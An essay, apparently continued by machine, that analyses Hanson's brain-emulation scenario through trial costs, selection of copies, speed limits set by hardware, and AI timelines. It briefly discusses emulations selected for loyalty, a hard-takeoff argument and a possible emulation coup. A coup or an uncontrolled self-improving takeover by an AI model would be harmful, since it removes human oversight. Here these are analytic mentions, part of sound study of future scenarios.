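Experimenters could make random changes safer by making them smaller. A large random change to a complicated machine nearly always breaks something, but a very small one is about as likely to help as to harm, just as a very short step in a random direction on a hillside is about as likely to go up as down. But small changes usually have small effects, which take a lot of testing to detect.

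### What one trial would cost

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a tweak raises test scores by 0.1 standard deviations, a little less than modafinil does in healthy people. She tests one group with the tweak and one without it, and compares their averages. The number she needs in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

d is the gain she wants to detect, and s is how much scores vary within a group, both measured in standard deviations of ordinary people's scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in 20 tests of a tweak that has no effect. The 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of size d. With ordinary people s is 1, so she needs about 1,570 in each group.

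Copies of one emulation would vary much less, because they start with the same abilities and memories. Their scores would differ only because of chance events and any differences in the questions. Nobody knows by how much, but suppose their scores vary 0.3 times as much as people's do. She then needs about 141 copies in each group, or 282 altogether. If each copy works on the test for eight subjective hours, the trial takes 2,256 hours of emulated time. The LessWrong essay derives two hourly cost figures from the hardware an early emulation might need. At the lower figure, $8,000 an hour, testing one tweak costs about $18 million.

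This calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the cost rises as the effect gets smaller. The number of copies depends on the square of s/d, so detecting a gain of 0.01 standard deviations takes 100 times as many copies and costs about $1.8 billion. Large harms are cheap to detect, because two copies in each group are enough to show that a change lowers scores by a full standard deviation. Leaving aside whether it is ethical to make badly damaged copies, the experimenter can discard them almost immediately, so fragility costs her less than one might expect. Most of the money goes on telling small gains from no gain.

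She also has to test many candidates, and some useless ones will appear to work by chance. Suppose she tries 1,000 tweaks, of which ten really raise scores by 0.1 standard deviations and the rest do nothing. She can expect to find eight of the ten, along with about 25 useless tweaks. She would have to retest all of these apparent successes, because three quarters of them would be false. The first round alone would cost about $18 billion, or roughly half that if every tweak were compared with the same unaltered group. She would have learned only how the tweaks affect copies of one person.

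Cheaper hardware changes this a great deal. The table gives the cost of testing one candidate on 282 copies at different prices.

| Price of a subjective hour | Eight-hour test | Test lasting a subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $90 million | $99 billion |
| $8,000 | $18 million | $20 billion |
| $200 | $450,000 | $490 million |
| $8 | $18,000 | $20 million |

The first price is the essay's higher figure for early emulations, and $200 is roughly its figure for what a senior professional costs now. The lowest price, $8 an hour, is a possibility rather than a forecast. It assumes that emulations could run on the amount of computing that Joseph Carlsmith estimated is needed to match the brain's abilities, and that the price would fall in proportion. His estimate is about a thousand times lower than the computing needed to simulate the brain's cells in detail.

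### Effects that take time to appear

Some changes would take much longer than eight hours to evaluate. A tweak to how synapses strengthen would mainly affect what the emulation learns over the following months. If a tweak makes a mind lose flexibility sooner, the experimenters might have to wait subjective decades to find out. Evidence from the brain surgery patients suggests that a short test could also miss problems in everyday life. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) reports that four adults with one working hemisphere behaved quite normally in the laboratory, making small talk and laughing at jokes. Yet all four described difficulties in everyday social life, such as having few friends or struggling to interpret nonverbal communication.

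Long tests also slow the search, because each round has to start from the winners of the last one. At five times human speed, which is about the most early hardware could reach according to the LessWrong essay, a test lasting one subjective year takes ten weeks. Buying more computers would let the experimenters test more candidates at once, but ten successive rounds would still take two years.

In Hanson's own scenario, though, neither money nor time is much of an obstacle. Emulations are cheap, and at their typical speed experimenters could run 1,000 trials of one subjective year each, one after another, in a single calendar year. The cheap copies and high speeds of premise 4 thus undermine premise 3. The cost of testing could therefore prevent blind search from working only early in the era, while emulations are still expensive to run.

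Blind search would still be poor at finding changes that help only in combination. A list of 1,000 tweaks contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Even at $18,000 a test, trying every pair would cost $9 billion and trying every set of three would cost $3 trillion. A redesign such as adding a new region to the brain would require far more than three changes.

Tweaks that help on their own are much easier to find. A single trial could test every tweak on the list if experimenters gave each copy a random half of them and checked which ones the better-performing copies tended to have. If emulations became cheap, people could assemble a large stock of useful tweaks this way without understanding any of them. Whether those tweaks together would take emulations outside the human range depends on how much their effects overlap, and trials like these would be one of the few ways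 to find out.

### Random changes to trained networks

People already improve neural networks that they cannot fully explain. Engineers fine-tune them by training them briefly on new examples, and steer them by adding chosen patterns to their internal activity. They can sometimes merge two networks trained from the same original by averaging their weights. Blind variation also works on neural networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights, which many researchers had thought impractical.

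Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried an even simpler method. They added small random numbers to all the weights of a language model, produced up to 5,000 variants, kept the 50 that did best on sample problems, and had those 50 vote on the answers to new ones. The results mostly matched or beat those of standard methods that used the same amount of computing for training, although some of the improvement came from better formatting of the answers. Random changes often helped large models but rarely helped small ones. Among 500 variants tested on seven kinds of task, those that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others. If emulations behaved similarly, a firm that chose among variants of an emulated lawyer by testing only how well they drafted contracts might unknowingly pick one with worse judgment of clients.

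Later work suggests that the changes to the weights may have mattered less than the selection and the voting. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the model's weights alone and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some words or word fragments over others. They then had the best variants vote, as before. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7 percent with the same number of trials. Averaging the weights of several altered variants into one network gave 62.0 percent, slightly worse than the original model. An employer might likewise get better work by asking fifty unmodified copies of the lawyer and taking the majority answer.

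Artificial neural networks are much easier to improve than emulated brains would be. A program can mark a network's answers to a mathematics problem immediately and at almost no cost, and the network's weights stay fixed during the test, whereas an emulation would keep changing as it learned. Engineers can also calculate which way to adjust each weight, which nobody can do for a brain. A general-purpose language model may have more room to improve at a particular puzzle than an emulated lawyer has at law, since employers would start with someone already near the top of the profession.

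### Selection without editing

Carl Shulman had proposed a similar use of selection on emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), with training as the main source of variety. He imagines an employer who puts thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of education, tests them all, uses the best to build the template for the next generation, and deletes the rest. This method doesn't require anyone to edit the emulated brain directly. Shulman also considers changing the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. He expects most copies altered in this way to be impaired or mentally ill, but a few to become more productive.

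The training method avoids the problem of fragility, because brains evolved to learn and ordinary teaching seldom damages them. But making more copies brings diminishing returns. If the copies' abilities after training follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9, so making 1,000 times as many copies increases the winner's lead by only about half. The standard deviation might also be small, because all the copies come from one person. And if the winner did best partly through luck, its advantage will shrink when the next generation starts work.

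Aging also limits this process because, in Hanson's view, minds become inflexible with experience. A template that has won twenty rounds of one-year courses has twenty more years of experience than the original scan. The employer could avoid this by keeping the winning course instead of the winning copy and giving the course to a younger saved version. Shulman expects some teaching methods to work for unrelated emulations and others to work only for copies of the emulation they were developed on. The more specific the methods are to one person, the more her copies will outperform everyone else's.

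He argues that these experiments favor what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, because most copies in each round have to accept deletion. The group must also recover the cost of its research, which is difficult if improved copies multiply freely and drive down their own wages, or if others pirate the copies. Copies with the same stable values could agree to limit their numbers without relying on patent law.

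Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that replacing everyone with copies of a single template throws away what the others have learned. If copies of the lawyer had spent a year working separately on patents, divorces and bankruptcies, each would have adapted to its own field, and there may be no easy way to merge them. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at patents than the patent specialist. Hanson expected an organization to innovate less if it kept only the copy that was best on average.

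He also thought that shared values would have drawbacks. Genes and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he expected any further push toward total loyalty to weaken something else, such as "mental agility". In a large organization whose parts adapt to different circumstances, finding and correcting differences in values might also take a lot of effort. He saw little need for shared values, because copies can agree before they exist on what resources they will have and when their lives will end. Ordinary contracts and property rights can then achieve most of what Shulman wanted from devotion to the group.

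In a note added to the post, Hanson accepted that training would have some natural efficient scale, with all the workers in a certain range of tasks copied from the same intensely trained emulation. He thereby conceded most of what Shulman's method of selection requires. They still disagree, mainly about how large such groups would become and how closely their members' values would have to match.

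Selection of this kind would probably be common in Hanson's world, but it gives little reason to doubt his expectation that emulations would stay recognizably human. Every winner is someone the original person could have become with the right teachers and enough luck. A winning copy might be a better lawyer than anyone alive today, but she would have learned the law the way people do. Selection could take her further from the human range if employers combined it with a growing stock of tweaks, or used it to choose motives as well as skills. Shulman proposes that employers select for motives by using exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations to find the most loyal copies.

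## How fast emulations could run, and what speed would gain them

Much of Hanson's scenario depends on emulations running far faster than brains. His fourth premise is that speeding them up requires no understanding of thought, and he is right on that narrow point, because the computer only has to run the same cell models faster. If each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, the computer must finish 10,000 steps for the emulation to live through one second. A computer that finishes them in half a second runs the emulation at twice human speed. The sequence of states stays the same, so the emulated lawyer comes to the same view of a contract. She can notice the change only by looking at something that hasn't sped up with her, such as a clock in the physical world.

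How fast an emulation could run depends on how quickly the hardware can finish each step and how much someone will pay for it. Published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of 200.

### Hanson's figures

In his 1994 essay, Hanson described an upload running about 260 times faster than a person, in a human-shaped robot body 7 millimeters tall. That speed suits the body, which is about 260 times shorter than a person and can move about 260 times faster. He calculated that a brain made of nanomechanical computers, which then existed only as a proposal, could fit inside the head, keep up with the body and use about 16 watts. He didn't present the 260-fold speedup as a maximum.

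*The Age of Em* gives two reasons to favor the higher typical speed of 1,000 times human speed. Hanson expects the economy to change so quickly that much slower emulations would see their jobs change before their careers ended. Much faster ones would have trouble talking across a city. Light takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel 15 kilometers and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, about as long as a person takes to react.

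Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed over a very wide range. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) explains why this rule should fail for very slow minds. An emulation that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory, so slowing an emulation down saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate put that point at one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an emulation running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

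### A hundred microseconds per step

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong essay behind the prices in the previous section, estimates a top speed of about five times human speed. It measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and AI companies use in large numbers. One emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of these chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the middle figure of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. According to a forecast used in the essay, the world will have 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else.

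Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. By one estimate, a human brain has 170 trillion synapses, and storing the strength and several other changing quantities of each takes 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 chips. The middle figure of 20,000 is based on the assumption that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has confirmed in a detailed brain simulation.

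The limit on speed comes from the length of a step. Every chip must finish its share of one step and exchange signals with the others before any of them can begin the next. At human speed they have 100 microseconds for this, and at a speed-up of N they have

100/N microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to calculate the changes inside them. Each step simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity, so at five times human speed it can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone. Even if synapses and communication took no time, the limit would be 100/11, or about nine times human speed.

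| Speed-up | Time for each step | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 kilometers |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 kilometers |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 3 kilometers |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 meters |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 meters |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 centimeters |

Adding chips would shorten the 11 microseconds, because each chip would have fewer neurons to handle. But cutting it to 0.1 microseconds, the length of a step at 1,000 times human speed, would require about 2.2 million chips. Computation would then fill the whole step, leaving no time for the chips to communicate, and a message between two chips takes about a microsecond.

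On this hardware, running an emulation slower than about five times human speed saves no money. The owner needs 20,000 chips just to hold the lawyer's synapses, so running her at human speed or slower costs the same $40,000 an hour as running her at five times human speed. Hanson expected memory to be the main cost only for emulations at least a million times slower than people. The owner of a very slow emulation could keep most of it on disks, which are far cheaper than a chip's fast memory, and so recover some of the savings that make retirement cheap in Hanson's book.

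### Where the gap comes from

The LessWrong essay's totals are 300 to 1,000 times higher than Hanson's 1994 assumptions for computation and about 25 to 40 times higher for memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a 2008 survey put the computation required at 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Hanson's computation figure is at the bottom of that range.

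The essay models each neuron as five compartments and calculates how ion channels open and close in each. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the simplest spiking neurons, like those in Shiu's fly model, take roughly 90 to 860 times fewer operations. With neurons that simple, the 11 microseconds would shrink to about 0.13 or less, and arithmetic alone would no longer rule out speeds near 1,000. But nobody knows whether a person's mind would survive the simplification. Engineers can buy more hardware without understanding the brain, but to simplify the model they have to know which details they can leave out. To that extent, premise 4 depends on the same unsettled biology as premise 1.

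The essay's author also assumes that all the chips wait for one another at every step. But signals take time to cross a real brain, and engineers can use that time to pass data between chips. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. A signal in their model takes about 76 steps on average to reach its targets, and their software uses the delay to bundle signals and send them early. At 1,000 times human speed, 76 steps of 0.1 milliseconds would last 7.6 microseconds, long enough for several hops across that machine's network at about 1 microsecond each. Some signals have to arrive after a single step, but short delays occur mostly in short connections, so a designer could put the neurons they link on the same chip.

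Synchronizing processors less often has brought only a small gain in speed so far. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, let processors run for several steps before they all synchronized, and recalculated any neuron that had received a signal late. Their simulation of a marmoset's brain ran up to 1.4 times faster than the program they started from.

Special hardware has achieved much more, at least for small networks. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up one model of the cortex beneath a square millimeter of brain surface. The model has about 100,000 simple neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014 a computer took several minutes to simulate one second. By 2023 a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips was running the model 20 times faster than real time, finishing each 0.1-millisecond step in 5 microseconds. A human brain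 has nearly a million times as many neurons, and simulations of that size have been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one from 2023, with 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, that ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain.

Some of these models also save memory in ways that an emulation couldn't. CerebroSim regenerates its synapses from a formula whenever it needs them. Senk and colleagues note that the small cortex model passes its usual accuracy tests even if all the synapses of one kind have the same strength. In an emulation, the differences between individual synapses hold much of what the person has learned, so the computer would have to store them all and keep changing them as the person learned more.

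*Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip*, a 2026 paper, has the same weakness. It describes an electronic network in which a signal takes about 11 nanoseconds to travel between the closest neurons. A 0.1-millisecond step is nearly 9,000 times longer. The network is this fast because its connections are built into the circuit, where each synapse has one of two strengths. Electronics is evidently fast enough for Hanson's typical emulation, but no one has combined that speed with petabytes of changeable memory.

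Progress on memory and communication may be slow. Zanichelli and colleagues show that peak processing power has tripled every two years over the past two decades, while the rate at which chips exchange data has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. The 200-fold improvement needed to go from 5 to 1,000 would take about ten years at the first rate and about 31 at the second. Chips with more memory wouldn't solve the problem on their own. If each chip held twice as much, an emulation would need half as many, but each would have twice as many neurons to update, so the emulation would be cheaper but slower.

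The LessWrong essay is about early emulations on chips made for AI, while Hanson describes an economy with cheap emulations and hardware built to run them, perhaps a century from now. His typical emulation runs 1,000 times as fast as a person, which looks physically possible but would require cell models much simpler than the essay's, much better hardware, or some of each. If the first emulations ran only five times as fast as people, the calendar year or two that Hanson expects the era of emulations to last would contain only five to ten subjective years.

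### What speed buys

If cost is proportional to speed, a firm can run one lawyer at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 copies of her at human speed for the same money, and either way it gets 1,000 hours of legal work every hour. This fits Hanson's view that the speed of emulations should not, by itself, make the economy grow much faster. Speed helps when each step of thinking depends on the one before, or when a large group would lose time explaining things to one another. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast. He also imagines a very fast programmer, or a small team, spending a subjective lifetime on one software system.

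Many projects contain work that doesn't speed up, and a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a share p of a project goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of laboratory work. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes a little over three days. The cells in the laboratory grow no faster, so the project takes a year and three days, about 9.9 times less than before. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only ten times faster.

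| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If half of a project is laboratory work, an emulation running at five times human speed already provides most of the possible gain from speed. Whether Hanson or the essay is right about how fast emulations could run therefore matters little for such a project, but it matters a great deal for mathematics, which is nearly all thinking.

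These shares could change. A researcher who could think for a subjective year before each experiment might run fewer and better ones. Hanson also expects fast emulations to use small bodies, about a millimeter tall at 1,000 times human speed. These could move tiny instruments very quickly, but researchers would still have to wait weeks for a mouse to grow up.

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a room from the anime *Dragon Ball Z* where people live through a year while one day passes outside. Nobody can leave early or communicate with the outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. A researcher would have to bring a year's food and every book and instrument she might need. If her laptop failed, she couldn't order a part, and if she made a mistake, nobody outside could point it out. She would also come out a year older. A software company or a hedge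 fund racing its competitors might pay for the room, but Gwern thinks the world with such a room would look much as it does now.

He suspects that people who see little value in fast minds are picturing them locked in this room. An emulation could exchange messages with the outside world and rely on its power plants and chip factories, although at 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes. Its body wouldn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates, which would use up a human's most productive decades. While it waited for something slow, it could work on another task or slow itself down.

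Switching tasks keeps the emulation from wasting expensive hardware, though it doesn't speed up any one project. A researcher who needs three days of thinking for each year of laboratory work could keep about 110 such projects going, if she had enough laboratories. She would complete about 1,000 times as many projects as she would at human speed, though each would be only ten times faster. A thousand copies at human speed could complete as many, but each project would take ten years, so the firm would get results earlier by choosing speed over copies.

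In 1994 Hanson expected early uploads to gain little from running very fast, because most of their colleagues would be ordinary people and most physical processes would suit a human pace. As more of the economy sped up, uploads would spend less of each project waiting and would gain more from running fast.

### Isolation

If the emulated lawyer runs at 1,000 times human speed, a biological human's ten-second remark lasts nearly three hours for her, and a weekend lasts five and a half years. If her husband is still biological, they could write to each other, but she would wait about a week, as she experiences time, for a reply that took him ten minutes.

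Ordinary computers would seem slow too, and Hanson thought fast uploads would use them less. In a LessWrong discussion, *Memristors which are close synapse analogs*, one participant doubted that many programmers would want to work for months in what was effectively solitary confinement. Another answered that the technology behind a million-fold speed-up would also provide very powerful parallel processors for graphics and other software, so fast minds wouldn't have to spend their lives at "some grueling terminal."

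Fast emulations could also keep each other company. Hanson expects them to settle at a few common speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and to give faster groups higher status. He also expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members would socialize mostly with each other. But two emulations 6,000 kilometers apart would wait at least 40 subjective seconds for each other's replies. Isolation would be worst for the first few fast emulations and for anyone who had left a family behind.

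### Mental aging

Running an emulation faster doesn't extend its useful life, measured in the time it experiences. Hanson suggested in 1994 that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, emulations might go mad in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn. In *The Age of Em* he expects inflexibility to end their careers within a few subjective centuries. A career of 300 subjective years would last 60 calendar years at five times human speed, and less than four months at 1,000 times.

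Nobody can yet test how long an emulation would stay flexible, because no one has lived for 300 years and people's bodies age as they gain experience. An eighty-year-old who learns slowly has both eighty years of habits and eighty-year-old brain tissue. An emulation whose cell models didn't age would gain the experience without the aging tissue. If aging tissue causes most of the slowing, emulations might stay flexible much longer than Hanson thinks. If the cell models contained small errors in how synapses change, an emulation might deteriorate much sooner, and at high speed this would happen within days or weeks of calendar time.

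Gwern's dozen doctorates would fit easily within Hanson's limit. At five years each, they would take 60 subjective years, or about 22 days at 1,000 times human speed. A problem that needed a thousand years of continuous thought would exceed the limit, so researchers would have to hand it on several times. Emulated neuroscientists trying to understand their own brains might have to do the same.

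## How long emulations would stay opaque, and whether AI comes first

Emulated scientists who studied their own brains would eventually learn enough to redesign them. Hanson's fifth premise is that this wouldn't happen soon, and that nobody would soon build human-level AI by another route. Whether the first part is true depends on whether "soon" is measured in the emulations' time or in ordinary humans' time.

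Hanson estimates that the era of emulations will last a calendar year or two by extrapolating from the foraging, farming and industrial eras. The economy grew faster in each era than in the last, and roughly the same number of people lived in each. If the pattern continues, the economy of the next era will double in less than a month, and that era will give way to something else within a couple of years. This calculation doesn't use any estimate of how hard brains are to understand.

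A forty-year-old human might keep the same job throughout this era, while a typical emulation would experience enough time for several careers, each lasting centuries. Emulations could therefore stay opaque for what feels to them like a long time, even if the period seemed short to everyone else.

The table shows how emulation speed changes the calendar length of the opaque period, assuming that emulations do all the research needed to redesign a mind and that nothing makes them wait.

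| Research needed, in subjective years | Calendar time at 5 times human speed | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 4 days |
| 100 | 20 years | 5 weeks |
| 400 | 80 years | 5 months |
| 2,000 | 400 years | 2 years |

Even if the work took 400 years, emulations running at Hanson's typical speed would finish it well within the era he describes. At five times human speed they would need 80 years, and ordinary people or AI might well finish it first.

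### Studying a brain that runs on a computer

Research on emulations would largely avoid the laboratory delays that limit other sped-up research, because the subject is also software. If a researcher and a volunteer both ran at 1,000 times human speed, a month-long study of the volunteer's memory would take 43 minutes of real time. The researcher could pause the volunteer in the middle of a thought, read the state of every cell, change one cell, and run the same moment again.

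In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander writes that ethics and the difficulty of operating on a living brain without killing its owner now limit brain science. He thinks emulation would remove both limits, but the ethical one might last longer than he expects. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book, Yudkowsky objected that a company testing shortcuts on emulations would be committing torture and murder. Hanson saw nothing obviously wrong with such tests on a willing emulation, or on oneself.

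An emulation contains only what its makers put into it, so experiments on one could not reveal a chemical signal that the cell models left out. But it would be excellent for studying how the known signals produce thought. Schons gives this as a reason to build one in his article for Asimov Press, saying that people will come to understand neuroscience by building brains on computers.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation "is not a stable state" because if human researchers can design AI with general abilities, emulated researchers can do it faster. She expected a world with emulations to end up with such AI unless research somehow stopped for good.

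Shulman had made a related argument in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a chapter of the Hanson and Yudkowsky book. He imagines a project whose emulated engineers work on making emulations cheaper to run. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on the problem, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then s grows at the rate

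ds/dt = h × e(s)

because each improvement allows the same hardware to run more researchers. The outcome depends on how quickly e rises with s. If e is proportional to s, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If e rises with s^1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and growth accelerates until it reaches some other limit. In all three cases, ten times as much hardware makes every doubling ten times faster. Shulman thought a government that took over the project could provide enough hardware for millions of copies at once.

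Emulations could become cheaper without being better understood. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected engineers to cut costs by several orders of magnitude by trying many shortcuts and checking that the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could save that much without driving emulations mad could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed.

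Both could be right, because there are different ways to reduce the computation an emulation needs. Engineers can discover by trial that leaving out a certain ion channel makes no difference, without learning anything about thought. But they have to know what a whole circuit does before they can replace it with a few lines of code that do the same job.

Shulman also asked Hanson to imagine an emulation that studies the relevant work for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then splits into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. In one month the copies would do more than 80 million years of work, and they could experiment on emulated brains. Shulman doubted that they could fail to write a superhuman AI. For comparison, Asimov Press estimates that a few hundred people now work on brain emulation. But Shulman's argument depends on emulations that take little computing power,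 and by the estimate in the previous section, all the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Hanson agreed that a rich emulation society would explore ways to reorganize minds. He expected it to find the easy improvements first, and his years in AI research had convinced him that the rest would be "very hard to crack". He added that such a wealthy society might still succeed, and that even faster growth might begin within a few years.

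Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Yet these tools didn't make the team dramatically better at inventing more of them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

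The example is a good reason to doubt that one small project could get far ahead of everyone else, but a weaker reason to expect emulations to stay opaque for long. Hanson's emulation economy would contain an enormous community of builders and users, most of them thinking very fast.

Artificial neural networks provide better evidence for slow progress. Their owners can already copy them, pause them, record every unit, and rerun them with one part changed. After years of such work, nobody can explain most of what a large network has learned. But people did that work at human speed, and emulations running 1,000 times faster would live through the same number of years in a few days.

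Byrnes expects the shortest opaque period. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he says that a period with emulations but no other brain-like AI would last "at most a couple years", unless something strange happened, such as a coup by the emulations. He thinks the makers of the first emulation would already understand how it learns, and his estimate is how long they could keep other people from using that knowledge. It does not depend on how fast emulations could do research.

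Hanson also expects leaks, and he found it hard to see how the first successful project could be much more than a year ahead of its competitors. He and Byrnes give similar figures in calendar years, but Hanson's is for the length of a whole economic era, while Byrnes's is for how long a secret would last.

None of these writers gives a good reason to expect emulations to stay opaque for long in calendar time once they are cheap and fast. The period could still last centuries in the emulations' subjective time, especially for what a particular person has learned, which would probably stay unreadable even after people understood the rules of learning.

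### Hanson's forecast for AI

The second part of premise 5 is that human-level AI wouldn't arrive before emulations or soon after them. Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered in the past twenty years. According to Slate Star Codex, they typically said 5 to 10 percent. At those rates, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson thought emulations might arrive in about a century, so he expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level by then.

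Hanson's method has some merit, because researchers know their own fields best and a question about past progress leaves less room for wishful thinking than one about the future. But Alexander pointed out that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson had relied on a few hopeful futurists for the date of emulation and, as far as Alexander could tell, hadn't asked any neuroscientists.

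Alexander also doubted that progress would continue at the same rate while the economy and AI budgets grew. Hanson answered in the book that extra research funding usually increases progress much less than proportionately. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it was about government funding and crop yields.

Alexander then argued from the history of technology that people have always built new machines before they understood the biology that does the same job. Engineers built cars from the physics of combustion, without imitating muscle fibers, and the Wright brothers' airplane didn't flap its wings. He added that even copying biology slavishly is very hard. On this reasoning, AI should come before emulation.

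Hanson kept his view after language models became famous. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a reply to a magazine's questions when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making news, he gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it would not come in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. He recalled that impressive AI demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983, and that he had since learned such demonstrations had appeared in every decade from the 1950s on. He preferred to track AI's share of world income, which was very small. He also guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another post in which he similarly expects a shift to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

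### AI in late 2026

Progress since then has been far faster than his forecast implied. In September 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quoted the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that no one will need him to prove a theorem again, though he might still prove one for enjoyment. By November, AI systems equaled or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

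Hanson was not the only one to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and expert forecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little.

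AI also speeds up AI research, a role Hanson and Shulman had imagined for emulations. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated in surveys that AI made their coding 1.25 times as productive, and seven months later they estimated four times. They may well overestimate the gain, and coding is only part of research. The update also cites an estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole.

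AI has not yet reached the point Hanson was forecasting, where it can do human work in general as cheaply as people can. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about how near that point is, and the evidence has not clearly settled it. But Hanson's method of extrapolation can already be checked. At 5 to 10 percent every twenty years, AI should have covered between 2.5 and 5 percent of the distance to human level in the decade since he published *The Age of Em*. The change in AI between 2016 and 2026 is hard to describe as that small.

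### Which is likely to come first

Forecasters currently expect AI that can automate its own development to arrive well before human emulation. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent, about twice its author's previous estimate.

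Schons gives what he calls optimistic figures for emulation. He thinks a convincing model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a mouse brain model might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years and the cost by a factor of ten. His human model would also be generic, so a copy of a particular person would take longer.

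| Event | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human programmers at an AI company | Median of mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| AI fully automates AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Redwood Research |
| First generic human emulation | Late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years | Asimov Press |
| Human-level AI | Median of about 2150 | Hanson |

Schons doubts that AI will shorten his schedule as much as people might expect. The work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. It also requires practical skills that take years to learn in a laboratory.

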